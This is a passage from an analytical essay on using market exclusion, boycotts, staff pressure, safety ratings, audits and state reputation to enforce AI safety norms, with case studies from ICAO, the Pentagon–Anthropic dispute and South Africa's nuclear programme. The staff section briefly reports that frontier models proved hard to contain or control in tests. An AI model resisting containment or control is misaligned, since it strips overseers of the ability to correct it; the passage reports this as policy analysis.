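Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a larger version of market exclusion in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organisation would inspect governments rather than companies, and certify the governments that enforced the standards at home. Each participating state would pass a law banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. Participants could also stop exporting specialised inputs such as chips to uncertified countries.

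The proposal could make both kinds of trade restriction a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its certificate. Isolation most often fails because someone keeps dealing with the isolated party, and this condition addresses that problem, as Iceland's rule against sheltering outlaws did.

Trager and colleagues drew partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and other governments can respond to a bad result. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand created a new regulator and made its airlines qualify again for their licences, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017.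 Thai airlines lost business because of their government's failings, which gave them a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

This worked partly because a plane has to land somewhere, and the country where it lands can refuse it. AI is harder to stop at a border. A customs officer cannot see that an uncertified model helped design a pump or wrote some of the code in a car. The rule might work for chatbots and other products that sell access to a model, but applying it to all goods would require records of which AI each supplier used.

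A careful company in a country with a careless government would also lose its markets, and might decide that its caution was not worthwhile. More seriously, the scheme needs the largest markets to join. Thailand could not do without foreign airports, but the United States and China each have a large home market and supply much of the AI that other countries use. Trager and colleagues expected states to agree first on the risks and the minimum standards. No such organisation exists as of December 2026, although the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement.

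### When a developer would comply

Suppose a government threatens to keep a developer out until it meets a safety demand. If the developer cares only about money, it should comply when

*annual revenue at risk × expected years of exclusion > cost of complying + cost of delay.*

The expected length of a ban is how long it would last if the developer refused to comply. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted only four weeks because OpenAI gave way, so the short bans in the table do not prove that companies can wait them out.

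The figures in this example are invented. A developer earns $40 billion a year, $8 billion of it from the EU. The Commission demands that outsiders test the developer's next model before release. The tests cost $50 million and delay the release by three months. The developer expects the model to add $12 billion a year to its revenue, so the delay costs $3 billion, and complying costs $3.05 billion in all.

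| Illustrative case | Loss from exclusion | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans the developer for six months | $4 billion | $3.05 billion | Comply |
| EU bans the developer for one month | $0.67 billion | $3.05 billion | Refuse |
| Small country ($0.4 billion a year) bans it for one month over privacy settings | $33 million | $50 million | Refuse |
| The same, with a one-in-twenty chance that the EU follows for six months | $233 million | $50 million | Comply |

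The developer breaks even at about four and a half months of exclusion from the EU. If it thinks the Commission has only a 50% chance of carrying out a six-month ban, its expected loss falls to $2 billion, and it should refuse. The credibility of the threat therefore matters as much as the size of the market. The last two rows show how OpenAI could rationally give way to Italy over less than a million euros of revenue, because it stood to lose far more if other countries copied Italy.

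In this example the maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is $1.2 billion. The developer would lose that much in sales in less than eight weeks out of the EU market. If paying the fine ended the matter, the developer would rather pay it than accept the delay. So the power to remove a model from the market matters more than the power to fine, at least for a demand as expensive as this one.

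The delay is the largest cost in these estimates, but the developer can cut it from $3 billion to $0.6 billion by holding the model back only in the EU and releasing it on schedule elsewhere. Complying then costs much less than six months of exclusion. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it kept its models that can process images out of the EU, citing unclear regulation. This outcome is good for privacy law, which protects people where they live, but poor for a norm about dangerous capabilities, because a criminal can use a model released in one country to attack a hospital in another.

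The formula omits several factors. A rival may use the delay to take customers who never come back, which raises the cost of complying, but customers who leave during a ban may not return either, which raises the cost of refusing. Executives may also care what people think of them, or agree with the norm. The formula still gives a rough idea of which demands a market can enforce. Most countries can probably get a privacy setting or a published document, but very few could get a three-month delay, and those few would have to convince the developer that they would not give up first.

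### Dominant suppliers and leaky borders

Governments may give up first because a ban also hurts their own citizens. To measure the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban on programmers, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country.

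The ban hurt users for only two days, partly because so many of them evaded it. Office work now relies far more on AI tools, so a ban today could do more damage. A government can limit the damage by banning one developer and leaving its rivals available. But if all the leading American developers neglected the same norm, the government would have to either tolerate the breach or go without the best models.

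A developer can also exploit this dependence by threatening to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and neither side seems to have wanted OpenAI to leave.

VPNs weaken a market ban's protection of the public more than its financial pressure on the developer. A teenager can use one to reach a blocked chatbot in a minute, so blocking Grok cannot stop determined users from making abusive images. But a bank or hospital will not build its systems on a service it has to access illegally, and business customers provide much of the revenue. Market bans do not restrict models that a developer uses only internally. If its most dangerous model is one of these, a ban can only threaten the company's other products.

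### Models that nobody can recall

The calculation barely applies to open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove it. The committee thinks the models will be harder to trace, because a company can download one once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products.

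One company the committees examined, Airbnb, runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States. Its Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb says that most of its AI work runs on American models. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

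A ban on Qwen would therefore cost Airbnb money without directly costing Alibaba any. Alibaba has no revenue at risk, so the left-hand side of the formula is zero however long the ban lasts. Alibaba would lose some prestige and some future customers, but without a material penalty the ban depends on prestige, and a Chinese company might even gain some at home from an American ban.

Replacing the models would also be slow. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Some derivatives of Chinese models are used in products with other names. Cursor, an American coding tool, used the Chinese model Kimi to build its own model, Composer 2, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If the European Commission asked a developer to recall an open-weight model, the developer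 could delete its own download page, but thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers.

Exclusion can do little after a release, as the case of the Chinese developer Zhipu shows. Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, and the United States later put it on the Entity List, which also includes Huawei. The House chairs say that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The listing did not stop Zhipu from publishing the model, and lifting it would not undo the release.

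*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House chairs recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Such a list would help enforce any market exclusion, because buyers and regulators cannot refuse a model they don't know is there. But the ban would depend on where a model comes from, regardless of how its developer behaved. A Chinese company that tested its models more carefully than any American rival would still be shut out, so the ban would give it no reason to test them. The chairs also want to build up American competitors, a goal that would make the ban attractive to its supporters even if Chinese developers met every safety norm.

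Governments could get more leverage over open-weight developers if those developers start charging for their models. The House report says that new Chinese licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that depends on those fees has revenue to lose, and a government could let companies pay them only if the models undergo safety tests. But the government has to make this threat before the weights are public, because a later penalty can only discourage the next release.

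## Pressure on AI firms from customers, staff and public ratings

People who cannot keep a product out of a country can still stop buying it, refuse to work for the company that makes it, or criticise the company in public. This pressure enforces a safety norm only if it reaches the executives and directors who decide when to release a model, and only if they think following the norm would end the pressure.

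### What boycotts cost companies

Some of the best evidence on American consumer boycotts comes from Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. His 2008 paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied publicly traded companies that faced boycotts reported in national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 gave in to the boycotters' demands, according to a Kellogg summary that appears in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Heavy press coverage made a concession more likely, especially if the company's reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference.

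That 37 percent success rate overstates how often boycotts succeed in general, because the sample included only boycotts that a national paper covered. Some of the concessions also cost companies little. In 2001 Toyota pulled a television advertisement soon after Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called it racist and announced a boycott, though Toyota also said it would spend 35 percent more with minority businesses.

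King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, measured how boycotts affect their targets' market value. He collected 133 boycotts and had enough data to analyse 177 company cases. He used an event study, as Teoh and colleagues did for divestment from South Africa. The average company lost 0.46 percent of its value over the day of the announcement and the day after. Results varied so much (standard deviation 3.6 percent) that a typical board could easily have missed the effect among ordinary daily movements.

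The damage grew if newspapers kept covering the boycott. On each day of new coverage, the shares did about 0.63 percentage points worse for every earlier article on it. Most boycotts got little or no coverage after the announcement, and the average was 0.59 articles. Boycotts by large organisations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as those by informal groups. Companies near the top of Fortune magazine's list of admired firms lost less at first than unranked companies, but newspapers wrote 4.4 times as many follow-up articles about them.

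Politicians also distance themselves from boycotted companies. McDonnell and Timothy Werner, in *Blacklisted Businesses*, found that after a boycott a company got fewer government contracts and fewer invitations to appear before Congress, and that politicians returned a larger share of its donations. A boycott by a few thousand shoppers can therefore hurt a company much more than the lost sales do, by making it embarrassing for more powerful people to deal with it.

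The effect may have weakened since King collected his data. He told Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research that the typical boycott hardly affects sales, and that with so many boycotts competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out". Customers who like what a company did can also buy more. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes a study of Goya Foods by Jura Liaukonyte, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu. Goya's chief executive praised President Trump in 2020, which provoked calls for a boycott. The company's sales rose by 22 percent and returned to normal within three weeks.

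### Leaving ChatGPT

AI companies faced their first large consumer boycott in February 2026. The US Defense Department had just cut off Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the department's classified networks. An online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

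The deal became public on Friday 27 February. The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent from Friday's level, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). New ChatGPT downloads fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of the app in Apple's store rose by 775 percent. Claude's downloads rose by 51 percent on Saturday, when more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

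These percentages look dramatic because they compare one day with the day before, and none of them gives the number of people who left. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had about 250 million daily mobile users after the backlash. The highest estimate of the campaign's size, more than 1.5 million people mobilised, appears in an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Even if all of them had been daily mobile users and left for good, OpenAI would have lost about 0.6 percent of that audience.

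OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Sam Altman admitting that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said the company would amend the contract to bar the military from using its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, and called the exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision". The timing suggests that the backlash produced the amendment, since OpenAI had been satisfied with the contract on Friday. But OpenAI gave up little by amending the contract. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had already accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI kept the deal, and its customers cannot check what happens on a classified network.

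The campaign also had advantages that a safety campaign would usually lack. Surveillance threatened users directly, and they could easily download a good substitute. A customer who learns that a developer skipped testing whether its model could help make biological weapons has suffered no loss, and may be glad to have the model sooner.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The government isolated Anthropic much more harshly, and it punished the company for keeping a safety limit. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but months of negotiation over the company's limits on weapons and surveillance failed. President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. On 4 March the Pentagon told Anthropic it had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally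 keeps for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

The label worried customers outside the government too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, according to a court filing reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Turns To Court After Pentagon's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. The company estimated that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, and possibly several billion. It had a reason to choose high figures because it was trying to convince judges that it would suffer irreparable harm.

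Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different results. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government-wide ban. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation under the other law. MeriTalk explains that this excluded Anthropic from Defense Department contracts but let it work for other agencies, and that contractors could still use Claude on anything except Pentagon work. In August Lin struck down the designation in her case, calling it "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

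The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The exclusion from military work was still in force on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

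The Pentagon met most of the conditions for successfully isolating Anthropic. The company had refused in public, so nobody disputed the facts. The demand was clear, and the loss fell on the company's leaders, who were preparing to sell its shares to the public. But those excluding Anthropic were less united. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Four days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, Anthropic and the president who had banned it both signed the White House accord.

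Anthropic was still fighting the case in November, about nine months after the dispute became public. Refusing had made it popular with consumers, which offset some of its losses and gave it less reason to give in. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had staked his reputation on the limits, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would also have damaged Anthropic.

But Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the work it objected to either, because the Pentagon found other suppliers. Military analysts had used Claude through Maven, a system for analysing intelligence data, but by early October they had moved to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the technology chief of Palantir, the contractor that runs Maven,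 said the change had not disrupted operations. Palantir has a reason to say this, since the Pentagon is its main customer, but no public evidence contradicts it.

This case complicates proposals for governments to use their buying power to promote AI safety. A government that can exclude a developer for skipping a test can also exclude one for insisting on a limit, as the Pentagon, the world's largest military buyer, did in 2026. Other developers could see that refusing the Pentagon might cost them billions.

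### Staff who can leave

Employees are in a better position than customers to enforce a norm inside a company, because they know what the company does and are hard to replace. In 2018, for example, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and several resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025, nearly seven years later, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

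In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and the board gave way within five days. No customer boycott or public rating has moved a frontier developer's directors so fast. But the staff used this power against a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's non-profit mission, not to investors. Many employees also owned shares, and the company was arranging a sale that would let them cash in.

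Staff can also make breaches visible. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. The demand was specific and easy to meet, and it came from the people OpenAI needed to recruit. Meeting it still mattered, because the agreements had discouraged the best-informed witnesses from speaking.

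*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports the most serious staff concerns so far. Many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think the companies can fix the problem, while others want them to stop training. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

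Neither answer commits the company to anything, and employees who disagree about what they want are easier to stall than the 700 who all wanted Altman back. Staff who resign also tend to be those who care most about safety, so their departure may weaken the norm inside the company. A researcher who resigns over an unsafe model can usually find work at a rival that is building a similar one. Still, the report gave outsiders information that no public rating contained.

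### Grades and missing documents

Public ratings are meant to put pressure on all the developers at once. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of the first edition in 2024 that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) more directly says the ratings aim at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so the index is a form of shaming rather than isolation.

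The first edition graded six companies. Anthropic came top with a C, and Meta failed. The July 2026 edition graded nine. Anthropic was still top, with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The ranking changed more than the top grades. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Meta rose from sixth to fourth since the previous edition and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers, so its conduct changed as well as its paperwork. The index may deserve some credit for these improvements, but the EU's rules and California's law began to apply over the same period.

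The ratings have led companies to disclose information. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the institute's survey for the December 2025 edition. But a company can improve its grade by answering questions it used to ignore, without making any model safer.

A ranking compares companies with one another, so it puts little pressure on any of them if they all get worse together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. These commitments would have been the hardest for the companies to keep. Anthropic stayed in first place despite weakening or dropping its own.

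In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

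The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that told nobody about it would also have scored zero. The companies had not promised to publish proof of most of their commitments, and the White House had set up no way to monitor them. Outsiders who wanted to punish companies for breaking the promise to protect model weights could not have identified them.

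Published frameworks are easier to check. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with published frameworks by the end of that year, so several signatories had missed the deadline by many months.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Journalists and researchers complained, and Google published a short card about three weeks after the release. It had called the release experimental and said that a card would come later, so the complaints may only have sped up its publication. Critics thought the card contained too little information, and 60 British politicians accused Google in August of breaking its Seoul promise.

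xAI took longer. It published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicised the lapse. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. xAI published a framework and a model card on 20 August. By then the EU's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for 18 days, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which calls for a framework. The law explains the date at least as well as the criticism does.

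Less than five months after xAI published its safety framework, Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children. The framework dealt mainly with other dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, so the images did not strictly break it. But they showed that publishing it did not mean the company had become more careful.

### Who holds the votes

The boycotts King studied worked partly through investors, who can sell their shares or vote against the directors. At some AI companies, voting against the directors has almost no effect. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to a Fortune article that month, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's stock elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1 percent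 of the vote through a single share. The founders keep that control even if they give away 80 percent of their holdings, as each has pledged to do, and lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg alone has about 61 percent of the votes.

Outside shareholders therefore cannot force either company to adopt a safety norm or to drop one. A company with ordinary shareholders might have given in to the Pentagon when billions in revenue were at stake. Founder control makes a company's conduct depend more on what a few people believe. Pressure can still reach those people through their friends, their staff and their own fortunes, though a fall in the share price would hurt them less once they had given most of their shares away.

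### Could audits show who broke the rules?

All of these pressures depend on someone outside the company knowing about the breach. Users heard about OpenAI's contract because OpenAI announced it, and critics noticed the missing Gemini card because anyone could look for it. A skipped test leaves no similar public evidence. If Axios's sources are right, the most worrying models are unreleased, so customers cannot boycott them.

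An outside auditor with access to the company's records and models could find such a breach. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish publicly verifiable evidence of how they have met each commitment. An auditor's signed findings would be stronger evidence than a company's own report. If those findings were public, raters could grade companies on what they do instead of what they disclose, and could distinguish a company that stayed silent about a breach from one that had none.

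Public pressure depends on publication, and the auditors under the White House accord report to the company's own directors. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accounting has the same problem, though the reputational penalty for an auditor can be severe. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about its client Enron, which had already collapsed. If an AI auditor's mistake comes to light only through a disaster, the penalty may come too late to prevent the harm.

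Large customers could pressure AI firms to undergo audits by refusing to buy without one. Many businesses already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines the supplier's security, because a break-in at the supplier could expose their own data. A supplier that lacks a report can lose the sale. A bank that buys an AI model faces much less danger if the model helps a stranger make a weapon, so it has little reason to insist on an audit of that risk unless an insurer or government requires one.

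## Why states are harder to isolate than firms

When Italy shut out ChatGPT, OpenAI could not retaliate by closing a market of its own to Italians, as a state could. A state can also defend its companies against other governments, pay for substitutes when foreigners refuse to supply something, and keep inspectors out of its buildings. Reputational pressure on states would therefore lack much of the leverage that governments have over firms.

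### What a broken promise costs a state

In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2006) argues that reputation matters even to purely self-interested governments. Other states believe a state that usually keeps its promises, so they offer it more in negotiations. A state that breaks a promise can expect worse terms later. But observers change their opinion of a state only when it surprises them, which limits what reputation can do.

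Guzman's model compares how much a state would lose by keeping a promise with two thresholds, X and a smaller amount, Y. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if it would lose less than X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only if it would lose less than Y. Below Y, everyone expects compliance, so complying does not improve a state's reputation. Iceland, for example, would gain no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Between Y and X, a state with a good reputation damages it by defecting, while a state with a bad reputation can improve it by complying. Above X, everyone expects defection, so defecting does not damage a state's reputation.

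The United States or China would probably lose more than X under a treaty to stop training its best models. Both governments see AI as a source of military power, and Guzman says other interests overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. A government that cheated would lose little reputation if its rivals expected it to cheat. Governments would give up much less by promising to warn each other about serious AI accidents, so breaking that promise would be more surprising. Reputation therefore gives the most protection to promises that require little sacrifice, and market bans had a similar pattern with companies.

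A state may also have separate reputations for trade, the environment and other subjects. Guzman thinks this would make reputation stronger in the areas a state cares about and weaker elsewhere. If he is right, a state that broke a stand-alone AI agreement might lose only its chance of joining the next AI agreement. The state would be more likely to keep the same promise if it were part of a trade agreement it valued.

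*The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) replies to Guzman's book-length version of this theory. Its main objection is that the reputation belongs to the state, but a government makes the decisions. A government with two years left in office has little reason to consider harm that the state will suffer after that. Outsiders also know that governments change, so they may blame a breach on the people in office and forgive the state once voters have replaced them.

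The Paris climate agreement fits Brewster's account. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States withdrew, rejoined soon afterwards, and gave notice of withdrawal again four years later. The other members had good reason to take back such a large emitter. Brewster calls exclusion "self-defeating" when solving a problem requires wide participation, and she says the same of exclusion from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Expelling China from an agreement on dangerous AI models would likewise free Chinese developers from the rules.

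She also argues that nobody can test Guzman's theory. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of trade law, the theory was compatible with either a large loss of reputation or hardly any. Forecasts of how much reputation a leading AI power would lose from a breach have the same weakness.

Brewster distinguishes a state's reputation for keeping promises from its reputation as a "good global citizen", which it can damage by refusing to make promises. About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States had broken no promise, so its refusal gave nobody a new reason to doubt its word. American officials attended the next summit, in New Delhi, a year later. The Paris declaration also contained little about dangerous models, so signing it would have been weak evidence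 of caution.

### Criticism from friends and rivals

Governments criticise each other much more often than they exclude each other, so there is better evidence about how states react to shaming than to exclusion. The largest collection of this evidence comes from the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, in which all 193 member states take turns receiving human rights recommendations from other governments. The state under review must say publicly which recommendations it accepts, and then has four and a half years to act on them.

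In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed more than 40,000 of these recommendations. They reasoned that a government can dismiss criticism from its enemies as hostile because it expects it, whereas criticism from a partner puts a valuable relationship at risk. They measured partnership by closeness in foreign policy, formal alliances, arms trade and aid. Partners were more lenient with each other, but when a partner did criticise, the state under review accepted its recommendations more often than substantively identical ones from other countries. Accepting a recommendation is only a statement, and Terman and Voeten say they cannot tell from their results whether human rights improved.

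Rochelle Terman, who wrote a book about why condemnation can make things worse, told UChicago News that foreign shaming increases nationalist feeling and hostility towards human rights campaigners, so leaders gain support by defying it and lose support by giving in. After Western countries condemned Uganda and Nigeria over anti-gay laws in 2014, some observers reported more abuse of gay people there. In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) expects anger and resistance especially when outsiders seem to condemn local customs. Some leaders may want the condemnation. An interview published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests that Vladimir Putin probably gained popularity from Western outrage at Russia's law against "gay propaganda".

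Governments do most of their shaming against rivals, where it helps least, because condemning a rival is easier and less risky than condemning a friend. *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler, 2026), a review of Terman's book, describes how governments can get around this by working through the target's friends. South Africa, for example, once agreed to sponsor a resolution against another African country on the assumption that an African sponsor would be more effective than a European one.

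The main American accusation against Chinese AI companies in 2026 came from the government of a rival state. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* in The Next Web. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

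They took this position before the public accusation, so it was not a backlash, but it does show how little the accusation could achieve. The accuser was China's main competitor and had a commercial interest in the complaint, and the two sides did not agree that the conduct was wrong. A complaint from Washington about missing safety tests would start with the same disadvantages. It might be more effective coming from a government that China regards as a friend, especially one whose companies build on Chinese models.

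### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa built nuclear weapons while much of the world was isolating it, and later became the first country to dismantle an arsenal it had made itself. It had plenty of uranium and, at first, foreign help, including its first research reactor, Safari-1, which the United States supplied and which started up in 1965. South African scientists developed their own way of enriching uranium, or concentrating the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Prime Minister John Vorster announced this in 1970, and in 1974 he approved work on a nuclear explosive. That year Portugal began to give up its colonies near South Africa, and in 1975 Cuban troops arrived in one of them, Angola.

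In June 1977 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gave South Africa's seat to Egypt. In August a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which joined Britain, France and West Germany in pressing South Africa not to test a weapon. France had particular influence because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station, at Koeberg. South Africa abandoned the test site. In 1979 the IAEA's annual conference rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegates.

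The United States also stopped supplying nuclear fuel for Safari-1 in the mid-1970s, and a 1978 law prevented it from supplying Koeberg unless South Africa opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. South Africa bought fuel for Koeberg in Europe and made its own for Safari-1. The plant that enriched the uranium for Safari-1 also enriched it for weapons, and the government kept inspectors out.

By late 1979 the plant had produced enough uranium for one bomb. That September an American satellite had recorded a double flash near the South Atlantic, the typical sign of a nuclear explosion, but experts still disagree about whether it was a test and, if so, whose. The state arms company, Armscor, had completed six devices by 1989 and had planned a seventh. Officials later put the programme's cost at no more than about 800 million rand, less than 4 percent of what Botha said the oil embargo had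 added to the country's oil bill.

South Africa had lost most of its foreign support, and its weapons were meant mainly to pressure Western governments into helping it. It planned at first to neither confirm nor deny having them. If it came under serious military threat, it would tell the United States and other powers in private, and if they still did not help, it would announce the weapons or test one.

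In 1987 the IAEA's board recommended suspending South Africa from membership. As the annual conference met that September, President P. W. Botha responded by announcing that he was ready to discuss joining the NPT. The conference postponed its decision, and Armscor went on building weapons.

De Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office in 1989. The enrichment plant closed in early February 1990, and later that month he ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, the day the United States lifted its sanctions. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993. By then IAEA inspectors had spent more than a year checking the plant's records, and they found no sign that any uranium was missing.

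Isolation probably encouraged South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, though it did not start it. Enrichment and the 1974 decision both came before the country lost its seat on the IAEA board, and the war in Angola gave the government a separate reason to want a deterrent. De Klerk told parliament that South Africa's "relative international isolation" was one reason for the programme, because the country could not rely on outside help if attacked. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation during the dismantling, argued in a 1995 paper that isolation can restrain a country up to a point and then push it towards a bomb. He thought South Africa had probably reached that point when the United States cut off its fuel, because it then had little left to lose. Both men had an interest in blaming foreigners, but most of the weapons date from the 1980s, which fits their account.

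Isolation did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons, since Armscor completed most of them when the country was most isolated. Foreign pressure had its clearest success in 1977, when South Africa abandoned its test site and Western governments still had something to withhold.

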